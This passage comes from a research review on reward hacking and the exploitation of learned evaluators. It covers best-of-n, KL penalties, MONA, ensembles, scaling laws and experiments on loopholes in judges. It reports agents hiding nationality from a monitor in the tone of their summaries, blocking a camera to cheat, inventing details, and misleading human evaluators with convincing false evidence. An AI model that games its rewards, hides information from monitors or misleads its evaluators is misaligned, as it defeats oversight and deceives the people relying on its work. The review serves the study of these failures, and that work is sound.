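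Many of the other differences were also too small to be significant, even though Huang and colleagues chose the best β for their method but not the best n for best-of-n. They suspect the tests were too simple. When an answer is either right or wrong, their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n will do nearly as well as their method. Pessimism is therefore most useful when the reward model is poor or nobody knows how many samples are too many.

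Stopping the search early loses less quality than one might expect. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) considers answers whose true quality follows a normal distribution. Even a perfect evaluator can only pick the best of the n samples, whose quality grows as √(2 log n). Going from 100 samples to 1,000 raises it from 2.5 standard deviations above average to 3.2. If the evaluator's errors grow faster than this quality does, the extra samples aren't worth having.

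### Rewarding one step at a time

Quantilizers, penalties and pessimism all limit how far a policy can move from a trusted one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object in *MONA* that this distance is not directly related to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. They instead limit how far ahead training can teach a policy to plan. The paper's senior author is Shah, who argued against Turner that a strong evaluator might be enough.

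In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for all the rewards that come after it. This is how an agent learns to prepare for later success, and also how it learns to prepare for later cheating. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It rewards each action only for

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens. An action that makes cheating easier three steps later gets no credit for that unless the overseer already thought the action was a good idea. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer. MONA therefore closely resembles Christiano's approval-directed agent, although Farquhar and colleagues use approval to choose the training signal and don't assume that the agent will want it.

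Experiments in three environments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the first two, the agent was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and both methods used the same rewards.

**Writing code and tests.** The agent read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program that had to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the agent to write correct tests so trivial that almost any program would pass. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent received less reward but wrote better programs.

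Farquhar and colleagues had an agent summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. They arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the ordinary agent learned to hide it in the tone of the summary, which the monitor did not detect. For example, it called a Welsh teacher's debts very low when she earned slightly more than she spent, but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had very little disposable income. Changing the nationality on an application greatly reduced the ordinary agent's performance but did not affect the MONA agent's, which was about as good as possible without using nationality.

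In a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, the agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the game when it detected that a box had gone in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one box, as intended.

In the box-pushing environment, Farquhar and colleagues also varied how far ahead the agent planned and how accurate the approval was. Planning a single step ahead was enough when the approval was accurate. With less accurate approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task reliably, but it began to cheat if it planned too far ahead. Even with very inaccurate approval, the agent did the task without cheating over an intermediate range of planning lengths.

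The protection disappears if approval depends on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and based the summary's approval on that decision. The agent soon learned to hide the nationality in the summary in a way that the copy would pick up. An overseer who waits to see which actions lead to high rewards may therefore approve the first step of a scheme without understanding it.

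MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. The programming agent could still write a program that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers, and any agent can try to make a single action look better to the overseer than it is. Developers therefore have to keep the steps small enough for the overseer to judge. Longer schemes may still occur too, because an agent may take the first part of one that looks good for other reasons, or bring a habit of cheating from earlier training.

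The main drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol partly thanks to a move that experts at first took for a blunder. A MONA agent would probably never have learned to play it, because nobody would have approved. But a MONA agent can still do better than imitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately predicts how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will earn at least as much reward as the expert. They intended MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow, and in early 2025 they didn't recommend it for the systems of the time, because people could usually detect and correct those systems' cheating.

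*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the box-pushing experiment and, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, confirmed the difference between MONA and ordinary training. It also introduced several kinds of approval learned from data, as a first step towards measuring how much approval can depend on outcomes before the cheating returns. Learned approval matters for any practical use of MONA because people can't approve every step of a large training run themselves. But an approval model is also a learned evaluator, and under MONA the agent can still exploit the model's errors one step at a time.

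## How much evaluator error a given amount of search exploits

If developers search harder against the same evaluator, true quality might keep improving, with the score slightly ahead of it. It might also rise, level off and slowly fall, or it could look fine for a long time and then collapse. The four positions rest on different expectations about which will happen. Researchers have derived all three outcomes from different assumptions about the evaluator's errors, and have measured what happens with real reward models.

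### When large errors are rare

The mildest result comes from Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They analyse best-of-n sampling and split each score into three parts:

score = true quality + offset for the prompt + error for the answer

The offset is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it can make all the scores too high but can't change which answer wins. Leaving it aside, they prove that the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

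√(2v log n)

where v limits how widely the errors vary. If v is 1, the limit is 2.1 for ten answers, 3.0 for a hundred, 3.7 for a thousand and 5.3 for a million. Going from a thousand answers to a million adds only about 1.5.

The proof assumes that the errors average zero over the answers a policy gives to a prompt. An evaluator may overrate long answers, for example, if it underrates short ones enough to cancel those errors on average. The proof also assumes that the errors are sub-Gaussian, which means that large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution with variance v, or rarer. At most about four answers per million can then have an error above 5√v. An evaluator whose errors are usually tiny but occasionally enormous meets this condition only if v is large, so v can be much larger than the variance measured in a modest sample.

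The logarithm comes from this second assumption. The chance that one answer's error exceeds t is at most e^(−t²/2v), so the chance that any of n errors does is at most n times that. This bound stays small until t falls to about √(2v log n). The errors don't have to be independent.

The search may adapt to earlier scores, but then both assumptions have to hold for each new answer given all the information the search has so far. An agent that understands the evaluator can easily violate this condition by choosing answers it expects the evaluator to overrate.

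Afrin and Shihab also bound how much worse the winner can be than the best of the n answers. The winner scored at least as high as the best answer, so its true quality can be lower by at most the difference between the evaluator's errors on the two. That difference is at most 2√(2v log n) on average. The bound allows true quality to fall as n grows, though only slowly.

These conditions are hard to verify for a real evaluator. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a related guarantee on school mathematics problems, using 80 pairs of answers. The typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for the small sample was about 0.61, which made the guarantee useless. They estimate that a useful guarantee would require roughly 100,000 pairs.

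### Why more judges stop helping

Developers can reduce v by averaging the scores of several judges. If each of J judges has error variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With five judges, an error variance of 1 for each judge and a correlation of 0.4 between their errors, the variance of the averaged error is 0.2 + 0.32 = 0.52. With ten judges it is 0.46, and with a hundred it is 0.406. It never falls below 0.4, because averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between judges. If the errors are normal, so that v equals these variances, the limit on the overestimate for the best of 100 answers falls from 3.0 with one judge to 2.2 with five, and to 1.9 with an unlimited number.

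In other words, the five judges are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding more judges like them can't raise that figure above 2.5. Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four real reward models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges.

Disagreement between the judges measures the error that averaging removes, not the error that remains. In the example with five judges, their scores vary around the panel's average with an expected variance of 0.48. If the correlation were 0.9, this variance would fall to 0.08, making the panel look more reliable, but the variance of the averaged error would rise to 0.92, making the panel easier to exploit.

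Suppose all five judges give confident prose one point more than it deserves. Every answer would get the same scores if confident prose really were one point better and the judges were right, so no calculation from the scores can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this for any shared error that varies from answer to answer, because adding the error to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's mistakes leaves the scores unchanged.

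Developers therefore need evidence from outside the panel, such as human checks or an exact test of the answer. If this outside reference is noisy, its noise looks just like an error shared by all the judges. Comparing the panel with two references solves this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, but suitable references may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two models from different families, both kept out of the panel. The correlation between the models' rankings was 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to prefer opposite answers.

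### When enormous errors are more common

Many quantities, including financial returns, are heavy-tailed, which means that the chance of exceeding a value t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if an evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high score while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays close to zero.

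For example, suppose the share of a model's answers that score above t is 1/t³, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy that produces such answers 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 15 points while diverging from the original model by only 0.15 nats. Answers that score above a million are far rarer, but a policy that produces them once in 100,000 answers gains the same 15 points with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Policies that go further into the tail can achieve any gain in average score with arbitrarily little divergence.

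This doesn't work with normally distributed errors, because extreme scores become rare too quickly. Doubling t halves how often the policy needs an answer with an extreme score but roughly quadruples the nats required for each use, so the total number of nats rises.

If true quality has light tails, a policy with almost no divergence from the starting policy must have almost the same average quality, so all of its extra score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the policy is not necessarily worse than the starting one. They prove that such policies exist, but whether training finds one depends on how it proceeds.

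Kwa and colleagues also prove a much more optimistic result. If the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty raises quality without limit, as long as there are always better answers to find. Since the score is quality plus error, the factor of e^(score/β) by which the ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability splits in two:

e^(quality/β) × e^(error/β)

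If error and quality are unrelated, the second factor is no larger for bad answers than for good ones, so the first factor steadily favours better answers.

The independence of error from quality matters a great deal here. Kwa and colleagues consider a case in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The evaluator's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 for answers with quality between −1 and 1, and zero for all other answers. The errors average zero at every level of quality. But if one keeps only answers with extremely high scores, nearly all of them will be middling answers with large positive errors, because excellent answers are even rarer. The search then stops producing better answers, although much better ones exist.

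To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger model's distribution for random tokens was ambiguous.

They then ran an attack algorithm to find text that the larger model would score as highly as possible. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model would write it with a probability of only about e^(−1340). Using it in 1 per cent of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is good evidence against exploits of the kind the theorem describes, which need little KL divergence, at least for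 that model, but the algorithm could try only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the scores, but a cap can create new errors. For instance, a trading system with capped rewards would receive the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### A reward model that passes its tests

Capping the scores doesn't prevent sudden failure. Suppose half of a model's answers have a quality of 0.5 and half have a quality of 0.7, and the reward model scores them correctly. But about one answer in a million is worthless and gets a score of 1. A test on 10,000 random answers would have a 99 per cent chance of finding no errors.

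The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty shows what happens as developers weaken the penalty:

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Average score | Worthless answers | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.60 | 0.0001% | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.004% | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.08% | 0.70 |
| 0.03 | 1.1 | 0.71 | 4% | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 11.7 | 0.96 | 87% | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 13.8 | 1.00 | Nearly 100% | 0.00 |

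The score rises in every row. Quality improves at first, dips slightly, and then collapses when β goes from 0.03 to 0.02. The reward model is the same throughout. Its average error was tiny only because the starting policy almost never wrote the answers that the reward model scores incorrectly, and training made those answers common.

Pessimism can limit the damage, but Huang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid it entirely if it chooses answers using only samples from the starting model, their probabilities and their scores. Suppose a good policy's answers are on average 10,000 times as probable under that policy as under the starting model. Then, even if the reward model's root-mean-square error is only 0.01, any such method can fall short of the good policy by at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

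Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether squared error is the right measure of a reward model's error, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer scores highest. They measure how often the reward model is wrong about which of two typical answers is better, and they judge the chosen answer by how often it beats one from the starting model. They find that best-of-n is optimal by these standards if n is well chosen, but that too large an n still leads to exploitation.

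### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of how true quality changes as search increases. They used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, always preferring the answer it scored higher. They trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each reward model, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as optimisation progressed.

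They wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

d(α − β log d)

α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000. The curve then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

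Both curves rise and then fall gradually. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to the starting quality at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. A developer who goes somewhat past the peak therefore loses only some of the improvement.

Larger reward models gave better results. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the models grew. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had much the same effect as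 stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues argue that random noise can't explain the fall. If the errors were normal and independent of quality, a higher score would always mean higher expected quality. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar view. They found light tails in the reward models they tested, so they suspect that the errors depend on quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

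Afrin and Shihab's limit on lost quality, which requires sub-Gaussian errors, grows roughly in proportion to d, but the fitted best-of-n curve eventually falls in proportion to d². So either the fall slows beyond the range that Gao and colleagues measured, or the errors aren't sub-Gaussian.

The reinforcement learning curve can also be used to estimate how much developers gain by replacing the reward model as they go. Suppose they cover the distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by βd log k. With four stages, the gain at the distance where the original curve peaks would be about 2.4 times as large. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that each new reward model is as good as the last.

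They warned that their curves might not apply to a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its evaluator, which their models could not do.

### What later experiments changed

Direct alignment trains a policy on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the quality of these policies, measured by GPT-4's preferences, shows the same rise and fall. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, did about as well, so the general pattern is better established than the exact formula.

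Gao and colleagues hadn't found a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, the largest achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, KL)

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in this model they give no information about any others. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 2M answers is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average, so further search can't find any more real improvement. Developers should therefore let the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the divergence would require squaring the number of comparisons, and would raise the gain by only about 40 per cent.

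Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they recorded the gain in gold score at the best n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, a curve that grows as log M explained 99.0 per cent, and one that grows as √M explained 80.3 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that returns diminish quickly, but it doesn't clearly favour the predicted curve over log M. They also only selected or reweighted existing answers, and a trained policy might have found stranger ones.

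Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies with language-model judges that chose between pairs of short stories. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of human-written stories, but training with the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, as measured by the gold model. Training with a reasoning judge that was 79.2 per cent accurate also produced a better policy than training with a later version of the same judge that was 82.3 per cent accurate.

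As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger judges generally trained better policies, but policy size had a different effect than in those experiments. With reasoning judges, the largest policy peaked after about 130 training steps, while a policy half its size took about 320. Within the range tested, weaker regularisation towards the starting policy led to higher gold scores, so these policies may have stopped short of the peak that a KL penalty is meant to keep them from passing.

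The gold model in this study was also a language model that gave only verdicts, so it may have shared preferences with the verdict-only judges. When a larger model compared the best stories from both kinds of training, it preferred those from the verdict-only judges in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, the policy that the gold model rated highest began 94 per cent of its stories with the same line. A human reader might well consider that a failure, which shows how an error can go unnoticed when the judge and the gold model share it.

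### What each position has to assume

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a mathematical argument for sudden failure. Their agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected score under a fixed function of outcomes. An untrained robot that behaves randomly will probably fall over and do no harm, but a superintelligent robot may rearrange the world to maximise a random function of its camera images. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent with an imperfect objective will cause a catastrophe, meaning a result much worse than random behaviour would have produced. To prevent this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

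This supports Turner and Baker if an agent can get close to that kind of perfect search. Their argument requires an agent that can find plans overrated enough to outscore the best honest ones. It doesn't require heavy-tailed errors, because a bounded score failed just as badly in the example with the strange answers. A score-seeking agent can look for overrated plans deliberately, without relying on chance, so a limit that grows with log n gives little reassurance about it.

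Shah's and Christiano's arguments depend on the agent being unable to predict the evaluator's errors. Christiano's standard, that an agent shouldn't be able to foresee which of two equally scored outcomes people would prefer, is close to Afrin and Shihab's condition for adaptive search. That standard would also have to be met as the agent improves. If it is, and developers replace the evaluator before training goes far past the peak, they can expect gradual losses they have time to correct. They would still need an outside check for errors that all their judges share.

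An agent that values diamonds also chooses between plans using imperfect estimates, so the optimizer's curse applies to it too. Turner hopes that such an agent considers relatively few plans and has no reason to propose a plan because it would be overrated. The mild limit is plausible under those conditions. But the agent gets its values from training, which is also a long search guided by the trainers' scores, and Turner's argument depends on the errors in those scores leaving the agent's concept of a diamond roughly intact.

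The most direct support for limiting the search comes from Marklund and colleagues, who also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. The right amount is hard to find. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak because they had a gold model, which developers normally lack, and Aouad and colleagues' rule describes how the limit should grow but not where it should start. A quantilizer's guarantee doesn't depend on how large the overestimates are, but it requires a starting policy that rarely does harm.

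## What policies learn when trained against learned evaluators

An evaluator may have many flaws, but training usually exploits only a few. Experiments published between 2024 and 2026 fairly consistently show that a policy tends to learn an error if it already makes that error occasionally and the evaluator scores it higher than most of what the policy would otherwise do.

### Invented details and unanswered questions

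Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of a rising score reflects real improvement. They built policies and reward models from open language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and trained all the reward models on the same pool of preference data. As a stand-in for true quality, they used a gold score from two larger reward models together. Judges from an unrelated model family agreed with the gold score on about 86 per cent of pairs.

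They then trained Qwen and Llama policies against Qwen and Llama reward models for 600 steps, with a KL penalty. They put all the scores on a common scale, so that they could calculate what share of the gain had no real quality behind it:

1 − (rise in gold score / rise in reward model's score)

If the reward model's score rises by 2 points and the gold score by 1.2, the gold score doesn't match 40 per cent of the gain. By the end of training, this unmatched share was 41 and 43 per cent for the two kinds of Qwen policy, and 61 and 66 per cent for the two kinds of Llama policy. Wang, Du and colleagues think the Llama policies did worse because they started out weaker and were capable of less real improvement.

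True quality levelled off during training. In one run, the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the reward model's score kept rising. The average fall from the peak never exceeded a tenth of a standard deviation. Gao and colleagues measured a larger fall after the peak, and Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the KL penalty. A run with a looser penalty did lose more quality.

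To find out what the policies had learned, the researchers removed one habit at a time from the answers and scored them again. When a Qwen policy was trained against a Qwen reward model, formatting such as headings and bullet points accounted for 35 per cent of the unearned gain. Under the Llama reward model, formatting accounted for at most 4 per cent, and lists of outside resources accounted for slightly more. Longer answers were associated with another 14 to 30 per cent of the gain, though this overlaps with the share from formatting.

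They also asked the policies about 300 things that don't exist, including studies, laws, novels and towns. An honest answer would be that the policy couldn't verify them. A separate test used ordinary factual questions.

| Policy | Reward model | Invented details | Left factual questions unanswered | Answered them correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama | Before training | 95% | 21% | 35% |
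| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Neither reward model could check facts, but they rewarded different things. The Qwen model scored confident inventions about half a standard deviation or more above honest uncertainty. The Llama model gave higher scores to answers that showed signs of diligence, so policies trained against it learned to explain how one might look up the answer instead of giving it. The policies invented details most of the time even before training, so training against the Qwen model mainly extended this habit to the remaining cases. Training against the Llama model changed behaviour much more and left one policy nearly useless for factual questions.

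One error, agreeing with a user who suggested a wrong answer, was common but hardly grew during training. Agreeing had a much lower gold score than disagreeing, but the reward models scored the two about equally, so training favoured neither.

Similar habits appear in models that people use. In three public model series, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, the share of answers with heavy formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points when developers trained the models on preferences. The share stayed flat in the next stage, which used checkable rewards and no reward model.

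### Auditing the scores

Developers sometimes have an accurate check that is too expensive to use on every answer. Wang, Du and colleagues simulated this by giving some answers an audit during training. An unaudited answer received the reward model's score as usual. An audited one received

gold score − fine rate × excess overestimate

where the excess is the amount by which the reward model's overestimate went beyond a set tolerance. They kept the chance of an audit times the fine rate equal to 1, so a given overestimate always carried the same expected fine. A simple economic model of crime predicts that all such combinations should deter equally well.

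| Chance of an audit | Fine rate | Wins against the policy before training |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Gold score for every answer | 0 | 75.7% |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones, probably in part because a rare but enormous fine lets a few answers dominate a training update. The fines also seem to have helped, since auditing 5 per cent of answers without any fine gave a win rate of only 68.0 per cent. But even when the expected fine is the same, auditing 20 per cent of answers takes ten times as many accurate checks as auditing 2 per cent, and most of the improvement had already appeared at 5 per cent.

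They also tried auditing only the answers that the policy's reward model scored much higher than a second reward model did. This gave a win rate of 73.1 per cent, but as the policy changed, more of its answers crossed the threshold for an audit, and the share audited rose from 5 to 8.2 per cent. Per audit, targeting worked no better than choosing answers at random. The policies also produced about 3.7 per cent more answers than expected just below the threshold, as if they were avoiding it, but the difference from random audits was small enough to be chance.

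Two common remedies did worse than no audits. Penalising length reduced the win rate to 60.4 per cent, and using the lower of two reward models' scores reduced it to 61.4 per cent.

### Which loophole comes first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict before training which flaw a policy would exploit. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. Its only reward came from a language-model judge that compared each answer with the correct one. Earlier research had found that such judges sometimes accept answers with no mathematics in them, such as nearly empty answers, bare assertions of correctness and text made to look like an instruction to the grader. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 such loopholes.

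They reasoned that training can reinforce a loophole only if the policy uses it and the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of times this happens in a training step the loophole's exposure:

answers per step × share of answers that use the loophole × false-positive rate

In two runs, the policy first exploited the loophole with the higher exposure, which is the expected number of answers per step that use the loophole and that the judge accepts. Each step had 256 answers. In one run, the policy used loophole A in 1.4 per cent of its answers and B in 1.9 per cent, but the judge accepted A 90 per cent of the time and B only 30 per cent. The policy exploited A first, which had an exposure of 3.2, compared with 1.4 for B. In another run, the policy used C in 2.1 per cent of its answers and D in 0.6 per cent. The judge accepted C 61 per cent of the time and D 90 per cent, but the policy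 exploited C first, which had an exposure of 3.3, compared with 1.4 for D.

In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy came to exploit a loophole. In all 12, the first loophole it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That loophole had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs, and was the one the policy used most often in only 2. A list of answers that fool a judge is therefore a poor guide to what will go wrong in training, unless developers also know how often their policy writes such answers.

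Lyu and colleagues seeded these loopholes by first fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 examples, about a quarter of which they had replaced with worthless answers. Without seeding, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers used any of the 14 loopholes, and three control runs against the most vulnerable of the four main judges showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Six further runs used much less seeding, with two loopholes in 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples, and exposure again correctly predicted which loophole the policy would exploit first in every run. The experiment is good evidence about the order in which policies exploit loophole answers that they already write, but it doesn't show that ordinary training finds these loopholes.

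The controls also don't show that a longer run would be safe. In the main runs, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards from a loophole before exploitation set in. Without seeding, it would collect fewer than 0.03 rewards per step from all 14 loopholes combined, even if the judge accepted every one. At that rate, collecting even 234 rewards would take at least 8,000 steps, and the experiment ran for 300.

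Exploitation happened only on hard problems. The training algorithm, GRPO, draws a group of eight answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers, the credit for an accepted answer is

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

The judges accepted about a fifth of the answers on hard problems, which gives an accepted answer a credit of about 1.9, and nearly two-thirds on easy ones, which gives about 0.7. A loophole therefore earns more credit when honest attempts usually fail. The hard and easy problems came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

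The first loophole doesn't always last. Once most of a group uses it, the group's average rises to the rate at which the judge accepts it, and only a loophole the judge accepts more often can still gain. In three of the six lightly seeded runs, the other loophole later took over for this reason. In two more runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the loophole that had dominated before. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, and then the policy exploited another loophole.

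In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a bias in the judge instead of altering the policy. The biased judge gave a bonus for certain words, kind wishes, self-praise or a particular format. They tested each bias on instruction-following tasks and on health questions. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight cases, starting between steps 68 and 478. They suspect that in the other two cases the policy produced the rewarded feature so rarely that training had little to reinforce.

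The policy found a bias sooner when the feature the evaluator favoured happened to accompany good answers early in training. On instruction-following tasks, exploitation began at step 116 for the favoured words, which were slightly more common in good answers, but only at step 478 for self-praise, which was more common in bad ones. Plausibly, training spreads the feature along with the good answers that contain it, before the bias itself has much effect. This is suggestive at best, because there were only six cases.

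Policies can learn to exploit a judge even if nobody plants anything for them to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training on medical and scientific questions, with a language-model judge scoring answers against written criteria. The policies learned to score higher with that judge without writing better answers, according to a stronger judge. Leaving out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step made the first judge harder to exploit, and raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3 per cent on one benchmark and 7 per cent on another. Policies can probably learn to exploit a judge much more easily through ordinary stylistic habits than through meaningless answers, because they already have those habits when training starts.

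### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

A policy can get better at its task while getting worse in another respect. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A reward model called Robometer used eight images from each attempt to estimate the chance that the robot had succeeded.

Before training, the robot opened the right drawer in 17.2 per cent of attempts and only the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. Training with the reward model Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. When Luo and colleagues instead rewarded the robot according to the simulator's record of whether it had done the task, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate barely changed. A second reward model had the same effect as Robometer. On a physical robot arm, the policies trained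 with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of trials, compared with 8.3 per cent before training.

A developer could easily miss this, because the success rate went up. Robometer also looked accurate, because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. But in most failures the robot achieved very little. When the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

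The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty explains why both outcomes grew. When the penalty is strong, its factor of e^(score/β) is close to 1 + score/β, so after rescaling, the share of attempts with a given outcome changes by a factor of about

1 + (average score for that outcome − average score overall) / β

Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all attempts. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored far above the overall average, so both became more common and fumbled attempts became rarer. Wrong-drawer failures increased even though they scored slightly lower than successes.

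In another task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and leave a decoy cube alone. It chose a cube by position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the right cube. In one arrangement, stacking the decoy scored 0.67 on average and stacking the right cube scored 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted trouble in that arrangement but not in two others. Training raised decoy stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in the first arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The same rule predicted the right direction in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

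To remove the undeserved credit, they reset every object that the instruction didn't mention to its starting position after each simulated attempt, then had Robometer score new images of the result. In these images, opening the wrong drawer looked the same as doing nothing. Success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. This fix requires a simulator that can reset objects, and the prediction rule depends on someone recognizing the wrong drawer as a kind of failure worth counting.

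### Convincing human evaluators

When people are the evaluators, the corresponding danger is that a policy becomes better at persuading them than at being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported an early experiment on this (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). One policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. People had three minutes to check an answer and ten to check a program.

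For the questions, training used either a reward model built for the task or one built from people's general preferences among chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, because the people in a pilot study had mostly relied on such tests. The rate at which people accepted wrong work rose in every case:

| Task and training signal | Wrong work accepted before training | After |
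|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the trained policies' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more correct. The wrong arguments had become more consistent, with more convincing invented evidence and subtler fallacies. The wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the tests that the evaluators wrote. People put in at least as much effort as before, so reduced effort doesn't explain the result. Policies trained on real correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong.

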